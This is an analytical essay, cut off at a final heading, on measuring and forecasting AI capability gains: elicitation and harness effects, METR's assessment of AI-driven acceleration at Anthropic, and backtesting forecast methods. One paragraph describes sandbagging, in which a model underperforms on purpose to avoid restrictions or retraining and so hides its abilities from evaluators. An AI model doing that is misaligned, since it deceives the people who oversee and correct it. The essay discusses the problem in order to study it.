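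OpenAI had already found the cause using an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and enabled compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the explanation.

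The dispute is about which test conditions are fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to all users, but not a harness designed for the benchmark. He acknowledges that different settings make companies harder to compare, but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both a Standard score, which is more useful for comparing companies, and a Provider Adapter score, which is closer to what a customer could get.

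Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake. Scores still rose sharply on the Standard harness alone, from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*) to 7.8% for Sol and 62.7% for Astra.

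### Old and new models, old and new methods

To separate the effects of the model and the method, a tester needs to run both models with both methods on the same questions. This gives four scores, as in an invented example:

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 45% |
| New model | 40% | 80% |

The score rises 60 points, from 20% for the old model under the old method to 80% for the new model under the new method. How much of this rise is attributed to elicitation depends on whether the change in method or the change in model is counted first.

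If the method changes first, the old model's score rises from 20% to 45%, so elicitation accounts for 25 points. Replacing the model then adds 35 points. If the model changes first, the score rises from 20% to 40%, and the new method then adds 40 points. Neither order is more correct. A common solution is to average the two results, which attributes 32.5 points to elicitation and 27.5 to the model.

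The two answers differ because the new method helps the new model more. The difference is called the interaction:

interaction = (80 − 40) − (45 − 20) = 15 points

These 15 points appear only when the new model and the new method are used together. Averaging splits them equally between the model and the method, 7.5 points each. Such interactions are common when a technique requires the model to already have some skill, as step-by-step prompting does.

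The 25 points matter more than the average for judging surprise because they measure how much the old model could already have done with the better method. The extra 15 could not have been measured before the new model existed. Even the 25 points could have been measured in practice only if someone could have found the better method at the time.

The interaction also depends on the scale. The new method helps the new model more in percentage points, but it helps the old model slightly more in proportional terms, multiplying the old model's score by 2.25 and the new model's by 2. The averaged share for elicitation varies less with the scale, and is about 54% in percentage points, log-odds and logarithms of the score.

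The experiment needs a fairly large test. With 100 separate questions for each of the four scores, the interaction has a standard error of about 9 points, so a measured interaction of 15 points could easily be due to chance. About 280 questions for each score would give an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of that size at the 5% level. Using the same questions for all four combinations usually reduces the number needed.

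In Kojima and colleagues' results on MultiArith, the score rose 75.4 points from GPT-3 with a plain question to text-davinci-002 with step-by-step prompting. The prompting accounts for 15.7 of those points if its effect is measured on GPT-3, and 61.0 if it is measured on text-davinci-002. The same four scores could therefore support a claim that prompting produced about a fifth of the gain or about four fifths.

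For Astra, one of the four scores is missing. On ARC Prize's non-public games, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7% with the Standard harness, and Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI tested Sol with similar settings only on the public games, where they tripled its score, adding 25 points. If the settings had either tripled Sol's score or added 25 points on the non-public games too, Sol would have scored between 22% and 33%. The harness would then account for about 26 to 31 of the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9%, averaging the results of changing the harness first and changing the model first. On that estimate, most of the rise came from the model, though the widely reported comparison still exaggerated the model's contribution.

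### Limits of the experiment

The old model may no longer be available, and this can happen within months. The o3 model that OpenAI released was different from the one it had previewed four months earlier.

Even if an old model is still available, it may not be able to use a new method. OpenAI trains its recent models to keep their private reasoning during long tasks. If an older model without that training fails in the same harness, the result shows that the model and harness don't work together, but another harness might have drawn out the ability.

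Elicitation also has no known maximum. Step-by-step prompting raised text-davinci-002 to 78.7% on MultiArith. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) then used an automated search to find a better sentence for the prompt, which raised the score to 82.0%. Prompting with eight worked examples had already reached 93.0%. Any score is therefore a lower limit on what a model can do, and the share of a gain credited to elicitation may grow when someone finds a better method.

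A tester can at least check whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues estimate this from the second half of the budget:

growth at the limit = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

A curve counts as nearly flat here if the score rises by less than 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. A model with a flat curve can still have a capability that the test didn't draw out. HealthBench scores were flat for every model, yet splitting the same budget between ten attempts raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. An attempt succeeded if it scored above a set threshold, and one success in the ten was enough. Testers should therefore try several methods and spend the same effort on the old model as on the new one. Otherwise, the new model may look better partly because more people have worked on drawing out its abilities.

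Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to deal with. A model might answer badly on purpose if it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions or retraining. More attempts reduce the effect of bad luck, but they don't help if the model deliberately fails every time. If it does so under both methods, the four scores will look like those of a model that lacks the ability. A later model that doesn't sandbag will then appear to have made a sudden leap. Further training on correct answers might expose the hidden ability, but rapid improvement could also mean the model learned the skill during that training. The tester would need to compare it with a similar model known to lack the skill, and even then a failure to improve would not prove the ability was absent.

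## Capabilities that existed before anyone outside measured them

Even when a model performs at its best, outsiders can measure a capability only if they have a suitable test and access to the model. If either is missing, the capability can exist for months or years before it enters the public record. For example, nobody had compared AI with the best human teams in virology, and outsiders couldn't use Anthropic's newest models.

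### Virology experts and the present

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study of how language models might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

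One question in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* concerned the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median participant expected that AI would not outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the test until after 2030. The researchers then compared human teams with existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025, more than five years before the median date.

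An error this large comes mostly from misjudging how good models already are. To forecast a date, a forecaster has to estimate how good models are now and how quickly they improve. Suppose a forecaster thinks that models score 20 on some test, that the best team scores 50, and that models gain 5 points a year. The forecaster will then expect AI to catch up in six years. If models actually gain 10 points a year, they will still need three years. To catch up in five months, they would have to improve about 15 times as fast as the forecaster assumed. But if they already score 48, they will catch up in five months at the assumed rate.

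The forecaster could have corrected the second mistake by testing the models that already existed, without getting better at forecasting. The virology result is therefore closer to an unmeasured gain than to an unforeseen jump.

It isn't certain that any model could match the top team when the participants answered. The institute says models reached some of the capabilities in the months after the survey, and o3 became public only in April 2025. But models were already close. SecureBio, which helped create the test, describes in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* its surprise at finding that models had begun to surpass experts a year earlier. That comparison was with individual virologists, a lower standard than the best team. The virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%.

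The mistake mattered for policy because governments had less time to prepare than the experts thought. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Someone who expected AI to reach that level only after 2030 would have seen little reason to act on the higher figure in 2025. A good test score doesn't prove that a model can help a novice in a real laboratory, so it doesn't establish that the risk had risen fivefold.

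### Dating a capability with a new test

Researchers can partly fill gaps in the record by running a new test on old models. When METR introduced its time horizon in 2025, it measured models going back to GPT-2, which OpenAI had released six years earlier. These are the 50% horizons on its original tasks:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
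| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |

A researcher dates a capability by choosing a threshold and finding the last model below it and the first above it. In this table, the horizon passed one minute between March 2022 and March 2023. If it grew at a steady exponential rate in between, it passed one minute around June 2022. No model in the table came out that month, so this date is only an estimate from the trend.

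The old measurements also show whether a gain was sudden. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the horizon grew about 150-fold in 49 months, or one doubling every 6.8 months, close to the seven-month average that METR found for the whole series. The horizon had been growing for years by 2025, though someone who first saw the measure then might have thought that AI had only just become able to do longer tasks.

This method works only if the new test includes tasks easy enough for the old models, even if those tasks seem pointless for testing current ones. If METR had used only hour-long tasks, the floor effect would have hidden the growth between these four models.

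A model's release date gives only the latest date by which a capability existed, because people inside the company can use the model before its release. Outsiders can test an old public model years later, but they can't test a model that a company has never released.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR gained access to such models in 2026. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research.

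The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no payment. It also shared benchmark scores, records of training compute and staff numbers, and data on how efficient its training methods had become. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, according to thezvi.

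The data covered three recent unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that their training ended in July, August–September and September–October. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says all three are better than any model the public has seen. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found is in scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. At that rate, the company made nearly two years of its earlier progress in one. Several ranges accompany the estimate, and they describe different kinds of uncertainty:

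| Range | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 estimate |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Estimates from alternative ways of analysing the scores |
| 1.3 to 3 | Values that would not surprise METR for the overall acceleration on well-specified tasks |

METR judges overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The last of these ranges is for that judgement, which also draws on evidence outside the index, so it makes sense for the range to extend below the confidence interval.

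### How much of it was AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, though it considers that figure very uncertain. It also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Researchers told METR they mostly used AI as an assistant, and fully autonomous work contributed much less.

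The timing fits this explanation. 80,000 Hours points out that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But timing is weak evidence when a company is also hiring people, changing its training methods and building larger models.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects on their own work, saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual productivity differs from company-wide progress. The developers in METR's 2025 trial had also thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

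A 12-fold gain in productivity could still be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that labour is only one input to research. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report. A simple version of her argument uses two equations:

overall speedup = (1 − s) + s × A

A = √L

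Here, s is the share of earlier progress that came from better algorithms, A is the speedup in algorithmic progress, and L is the speedup in researchers' labour. The first equation assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. The square root assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and that only labour speeds up.

If algorithms supplied 60% of earlier progress, doubling the overall rate requires algorithmic progress to become 2.7 times as fast and labour about seven times as fast. Cotra's range for labour is four to nine times. She raises the figure to about ten because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

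That is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the agreement is only weak evidence that they estimated their gains correctly, because the result depends on the exponent chosen for labour. If that exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.5 in the second equation, the required speedup would be 26-fold. The calculation does show that large personal gains and a modest overall acceleration can occur together.

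### One step or a steeper slope

If the record left out the unreleased models, readers could interpret it as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 instead of a lasting acceleration.

An invented example shows why the two explanations are hard to separate at first. Suppose a company's index had been rising by 16 points a year. On one account, a new model adds 8 points in April and growth then returns to 16 points a year. On the other, growth doubled to 32 points a year in October 2025. The table gives the distance above the old trend:

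| Date | A single step in April | Twice the old rate since October |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0 points | 4 points |
| April 2026 | 8 points | 8 points |
| July 2026 | 8 points | 12 points |
| October 2026 | 8 points | 16 points |

The two explanations predict the same score in April. Their predictions for January differ by only 4 points, which measurement error could hide. By October they differ by 8 points, so the newest models provide the best evidence. If the company keeps those models private, or releases only smaller ones, outsiders may not see the difference until much later.

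Results from the unreleased models supported the steeper slope. Anthropic had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that METR got 1.9 times after adding newer models. But a step and a steeper slope can occur together. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. According to 80,000 Hours, allowing for that gain lowers the acceleration to about 1.4 times.

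In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph with an AI model's help and reached a similar conclusion. In that analysis, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well, but a jump alone does not.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out such a jump. A company's computing power can grow at a steady average rate while the size of its largest training runs increases in occasional steps. One unusually large run could put a model above the trend without any lasting acceleration in compute. The scores support faster progress after Mythos, but the multiple depends on how much of the Mythos gain is counted as a one-off. The trend-break tests described earlier can't determine that share with so few models.

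### What a release delay hides

A delay between training and release doesn't by itself hide an acceleration. If every model comes out exactly four months after its training ends, the public record has the same slope as the internal one and is simply four months late. The slope changes if the delay changes:

public growth rate = internal growth rate × (1 − increase in delay per year)

Suppose the delay between a company reaching a capability and outsiders measuring it grows from two months to five over one year. Outsiders then see only nine months of internal progress in twelve months, so an internal acceleration of 1.9 times would look to them like about 1.4 times. If the company shortened its delays instead, the public record would exaggerate the acceleration.

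Faster progress also means that more goes unmeasured during the same delay. On METR's graph, the later trend rises about 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times the earlier rate, so the earlier rate was about 15. A four-month delay would therefore leave about 10 points of progress unmeasured now, compared with about 5 before.

The lead over public models was sometimes smaller. On METR's graph, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models. By dprkay's reading, the unreleased versions were only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. The lead probably grew later, as Anthropic finished training newer models without releasing them.

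Anyone repeating this comparison needs to use the same kind of date for every model. Plotting public models by release date and private ones by the date training ended makes the private models appear too early and the recent slope too steep.

A lack of public reports of a capability is also less reassuring when only the developer can use the model, because outsiders have had no chance to observe the capability. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and wrote that the company's evidence alone would probably not have convinced METR that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR accepted the conclusion partly because there were no public reports of Claude Opus 4.6 automating a key area of research. That was reasonable because many outsiders could use the model.

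### What people had expected

METR's report says that a clear acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in computing power. Ryan Greenblatt forecast that AI would multiply progress in 2026 by 1.15 to 1.3.

It would be misleading to compare that range directly with 1.9, because METR's figure includes acceleration from every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, its contribution is:

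1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

That is well above Greenblatt's range. The same calculation at the bottom of METR's confidence interval gives 1.4, which is also above the range. If the overall figure is 1.9, 1.3 can be right only if AI accounts for no more than a third of the acceleration. But if the true acceleration is close to 1.3, the lowest value METR said would not surprise it, AI's contribution would be 1.24, which is inside the range. The forecast probably missed, but METR's judgement is too uncertain to rule out that it was correct.

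The forecast's wording also matters because AI's contribution grew over time, so an average for all of 2026 would be lower than the speedup in October. This ambiguity doesn't seem to have changed Greenblatt's view. 80,000 Hours reports that he said he was seriously wrong and changed his expectations a lot.

Another analysis, *My picture of the present in AI*, shows how people could reasonably have arrived at a low figure. It estimated that engineering work had become 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of research labour, experiments need computing power, and better algorithms are only part of AI progress. It estimated the speedup at the time of writing, so it isn't a failed forecast for October. Its argument about bottlenecks is also compatible with METR's result if the gain in labour later became much larger.

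Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes both kinds of error found in the virology case. He had underestimated how good AI already was at AI research and how quickly it was improving. Earlier access to internal evaluations could have corrected the first belief. Correcting the second would have required a series of results, because the rate of improvement cannot be measured from one score.

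Davidson updated strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting a runaway acceleration afterwards. A doubling rules out the strongest claims that limited computing power would prevent any large speedup, but computing power could still run short later.

Readers of Anthropic's recent system cards had less reason to be surprised. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The later figure of 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 was well within METR's eventual interval. METR mainly contributed independent access to the newest models and to evidence outside the index.

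### Evidence the public can't check

METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR could disclose which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, but not the evidence itself. It acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what caused the speedup would help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate safety concern, but he acknowledged that Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy. Readers can't tell how much each reason contributed to a particular redaction.

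The redactions make METR's conclusion harder for outsiders to criticise as well as to support. When Ord offered his lower estimate, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part it could publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously, but outsiders can't tell whether that evidence would answer Ord's objection. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine them.

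Anthropic's redactions weaken the attribution to AI most, because they remove METR's main reasons for it. Of the 11 researchers quoted in the report, dprkay counts two who named hiring as the largest or one of the two largest factors. Another researcher preferred a different explanation that does not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation too. The published evidence therefore supports an acceleration better than it supports the 80% figure.

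The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the acceleration with public data. 80,000 Hours reports that he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. Such checks can test whether models improved faster, but they can't show what happened inside the company to cause it.

Anthropic's public statements had also lagged behind its internal estimates. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same risk report, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. By that figure the public statement was technically correct, but it would have led most readers to imagine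 a smaller speedup. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI plausibly caused the increase. A benchmark estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is too uncertain to show whether the company has crossed that threshold. Anthropic first told investors that it might reach the threshold imminently. According to 80,000 Hours, a later filing said that it had crossed it, based partly on what the company expected from its next models. On 5 November McCandlish promised a report within weeks on Anthropic's analysis of its pace and where it stands under the policy.

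### Faster on which tasks?

METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and checkable results. The index consists mainly of such tasks, which METR lists as one reason the index may overestimate the acceleration. Data on real research work could help show whether it does, but Naam notes that Anthropic has not released any comparable to OpenAI's and Google's.

METR also found that the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect on the real world. In mathematics, for example, 80,000 Hours points out that benchmark scores have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems. Models can become able to do something much more important while their test scores rise only slightly.

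METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were unusually low, so part of its later growth was catching up. Another is that its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' were. Catching up would be real progress for Anthropic, but weaker evidence that the whole frontier had sped up by as much.

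METR published separate tests of public models on 20 November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Even after a company releases a model, outsiders need tests difficult enough to show what it can do.

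## Could the gain have been predicted from earlier data?

In a backtest, the analyst picks a date before the gain, makes a forecast from what people knew then, and compares it with what happened. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's overall loss is much easier to predict than its specific abilities. Several groups have since tried to predict the abilities as well.

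### How to run a backtest

1. Freeze the information. Choose a cutoff date and keep only the results available by then, with the values people had at the time.
2. Fix the methods. Write down each forecasting method, the data it will use and how to combine the forecasts, before seeing how well any of them predicts the gain.
3. Produce an interval. A single number can't show whether an error was surprisingly large, so each method should give a range, such as an 80% prediction interval.
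4. Compare the interval with the outcome, using the same version of the test and the same elicitation as in the earlier results.
5. Repeat the exercise from other cutoff dates. If a method's 80% intervals contained only half of past outcomes, one more miss is not much of a surprise.

The most obvious problem is hindsight bias, because an analyst who knows the outcome will find the evidence for it more convincing than it seemed at the time. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a strict cutoff for AI forecasters, which can search an archive and the live web but see only material published before the forecast date. Its 287 questions cover fields such as finance, sport and politics rather than focusing on AI capabilities. The AI models must also have finished training before the events, or their training data may contain the answers. Human analysts can't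 unlearn the outcome, so a forecast written at the time is better evidence than one reconstructed later.

A backtest can also include information from the future if its data were revised later. The earlier calculation that put o1-preview just above the ECI trend has this flaw. The index did not exist in September 2024, and Epoch AI fits all models together, so later results can change the scores of older models. METR's change of task suite raised the estimated growth in time horizons since 2023 from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. A backtest of a forecast from early 2025 that used the new estimates would assume a steeper trend than anyone could have seen then.

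Analysts can also go wrong by choosing the forecasting method after seeing the outcome. Suppose an analyst has five methods with no predictive value, each with a 20% chance of covering the outcome by luck. If their errors are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one covers it, and the analyst can present that one as proof that the gain was predictable. Choosing afterward can also make a predictable gain look like a surprise. If all five methods instead give well-calibrated 80% intervals, again with independent errors, there is a 67% chance that at least one misses, and the analyst can cite that miss as evidence of a surprise.

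*The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026) describes the same problem in building trading systems. Strategies that performed spectacularly on past prices failed under proper testing because the search had fitted them to noise. Saks proposes widening a published forecast's interval according to how many variants the forecaster tried, but forecasters rarely disclose that number. The size of the correction is also hard to guess. Saks predicted that it would widen one well-known forecast's interval by a factor of at least 2.3, but the actual factor was 1.285.

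Fixing a panel of methods in advance avoids the need for that correction, because the analyst can no longer choose a method to get a particular answer. If a majority of the five must cover the outcome, the chance that five methods no better than guessing pass falls from 67% to 6%, while five sound methods pass 94% of the time. Real methods share much of their data, so their errors are correlated and the protection is weaker than these figures suggest.

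### Extrapolating from smaller training runs

A developer can train small models in the same way as a planned large one and extend the trend. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known example. To predict GPT-4's loss, OpenAI used this formula:

loss = a × C^b + c

C is the training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's loss shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results, and reports that the prediction was highly accurate.

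Predicting an ability is harder. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, OpenAI used a second formula:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Suppose a small model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and each tenfold increase in compute divides the negative logarithm of the pass rate by 1.5. The pass rate then rises to 22% after the first increase, 36% after the second and 51% after the third. OpenAI extrapolated over the same thousandfold range of compute.

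OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished. It sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. This is stronger evidence than a backtest because nobody knew the outcome yet. But small models solve the hardest problems too rarely for anyone to estimate a pass rate, and a new ability would be most likely to appear on those problems. OpenAI also gave no intervals for its predictions, so readers can't tell how large an error would have counted as a failure.

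On another task, Hindsight Neglect, the trend reversed. The model must judge by the odds whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of whether it won. The worked examples in the prompt have correct answers but are misleading. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models started near chance and fell below it as training compute passed about 10²² operations. GPT-4 did much better than the smaller models, so a forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted a decline instead of a gain.

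In 2023, OpenAI hoped that registering predictions before large training runs would become a common goal in the field. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Small-Scale Experiments* that scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to model size, data and compute, had yet to deliver fully on their promise of experiments that need little compute. They attribute this to poor tuning of training settings such as the learning rate. They fitted a curve to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no trend. With 64 combinations, the trend was clear but extrapolated poorly. The extrapolation was accurate only with 256.

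Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. Careless tuning raises the loss of small models more than that of large ones, which tends to make the fitted curve too steep. Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors even when the tuning is good. OpenAI's success is still credible, because it had built its training system to behave predictably at different sizes. But outsiders can't repeat the extrapolation without the developer's small runs.

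### Predicting one benchmark from others

Outsiders can use public models from many developers, but these turn compute into ability with very different efficiency, and for many the compute is secret. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced compute with scores on standard benchmarks. From the scores of 77 models, they calculated the weighted averages that best summarise how models differ. One such average explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. They then predicted a model's score on a new task from its three averages, S₁ to S₃:

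score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b))

The weights w and the constant b come from fitting the formula to weaker models. For most tests, the researchers fitted it to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The tasks included four from BIG-Bench that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The predictions were far more accurate than those based on training compute. The method also predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of multi-step tasks from the scores of weaker models.

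Splitting models by compute doesn't ensure that predictions use only earlier data, since a small model can be newer than a large one. But Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and later checked them on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1-405B. They report that the predictions held. That check ended on 1 September 2024, days before OpenAI released o1-preview, so it doesn't show whether the same curves fit reasoning models.

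The method also can't predict when a gain will come, because it needs the new model's scores on other benchmarks first. It can show that a surprising result on one test was consistent with the model's general ability, but not whether anyone could have foreseen a model of that ability by that date.

### Predicting scores from release dates

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, addressed timing by adding a step:

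general ability = a + b × release date

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + d × general ability))

They measured a model's general ability either by the single average that best summarises its benchmark scores, as in Ruan's method, or by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. They also tried predicting scores directly, without estimating general ability first. They tried each of these three approaches starting from the release date and from training compute, which made six methods.

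To backtest them, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the best models in the second, then used the first two groups to predict the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points:

| Middle step | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
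| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Average of benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

For their real forecasts, they combined release dates with Arena ratings, because almost all leading models have a rating. They published the forecasts in February 2025, and the results of AI Digest's survey now make it possible to check them:

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Median forecast in the survey | Outcome, end of 2025 |
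|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The typical error on the first two benchmarks was about 12 points, somewhat worse than the 9.5 in the backtest. A larger error was to be expected, because the forecasts were for almost a year ahead and some of the backtest's windows covered only two months. The researchers had also assumed that a model could score 100% on SWE-bench Verified, before OpenAI found that 16% of its problems were faulty.

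On Cybench, the formula did only four points better than the survey's respondents. This weakens Epoch AI's suggestion that respondents went wrong by not extending the trend. Pimpale and colleagues thought that testers had put little effort into elicitation on Cybench, so part of the later gain may have been ability that earlier tests had missed.

On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of elicitation can change whether a result looks higher or lower than forecast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the researchers' simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one, so they made a separate forecast of 54% for models in the simple harness. The record of 80.9% looks like a surprise gain of 27 points against that forecast, but it was six points below the forecast for well-elicited models.

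The central forecast for RE-Bench was a score of 1 in December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The best score had passed 1 by the end of 2025, a year ahead of the central date but probably inside the interval. An interval of almost eight years is easy to hit, so this result is little evidence of whether the gain was foreseeable.

### Revealing an ability before it appears

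If every existing model scores at chance, there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to create one. They fine-tuned weak models, meaning that they trained them further on examples of the task, and found that the ability then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would. More examples moved the threshold further. They modelled the effect with two formulas:

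score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k × (log D)^α + C

L is the model's loss before fine-tuning, and B is the score of a model that lacks the ability. The score starts to rise when the loss falls below the threshold E, which depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D. The other letters are constants to fit. To predict when the ability will appear without fine-tuning, the researchers set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

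They fitted the formulas to versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked them on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 units of loss of the true one. They then removed the strongest of the small versions to see how far ahead the method worked. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's data, the results correspond to these lead times:

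| Test | Lead in training compute | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3-fold | 14 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9-fold | 13 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3-fold | 8 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9-fold | 6 months |

OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation was much longer, but it covered problems that small models could already solve sometimes.

The test favours the method in several ways. The larger models already existed, and the comparison that supported the logarithm in the second formula used the same four tests. The tolerance of 0.1 is generous for large models. The researchers' own conversion for Meta's LLaMA 2 models equates an improvement of 0.15 with going from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion, so an error of 0.1 would correspond to a nearly threefold error in size.

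That conversion comes from the method's one real forecast. LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Testing the prediction would require a larger model trained on the same data. They don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or draws out an ability it already has. They also warn that the method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills.

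### How often the trends fail

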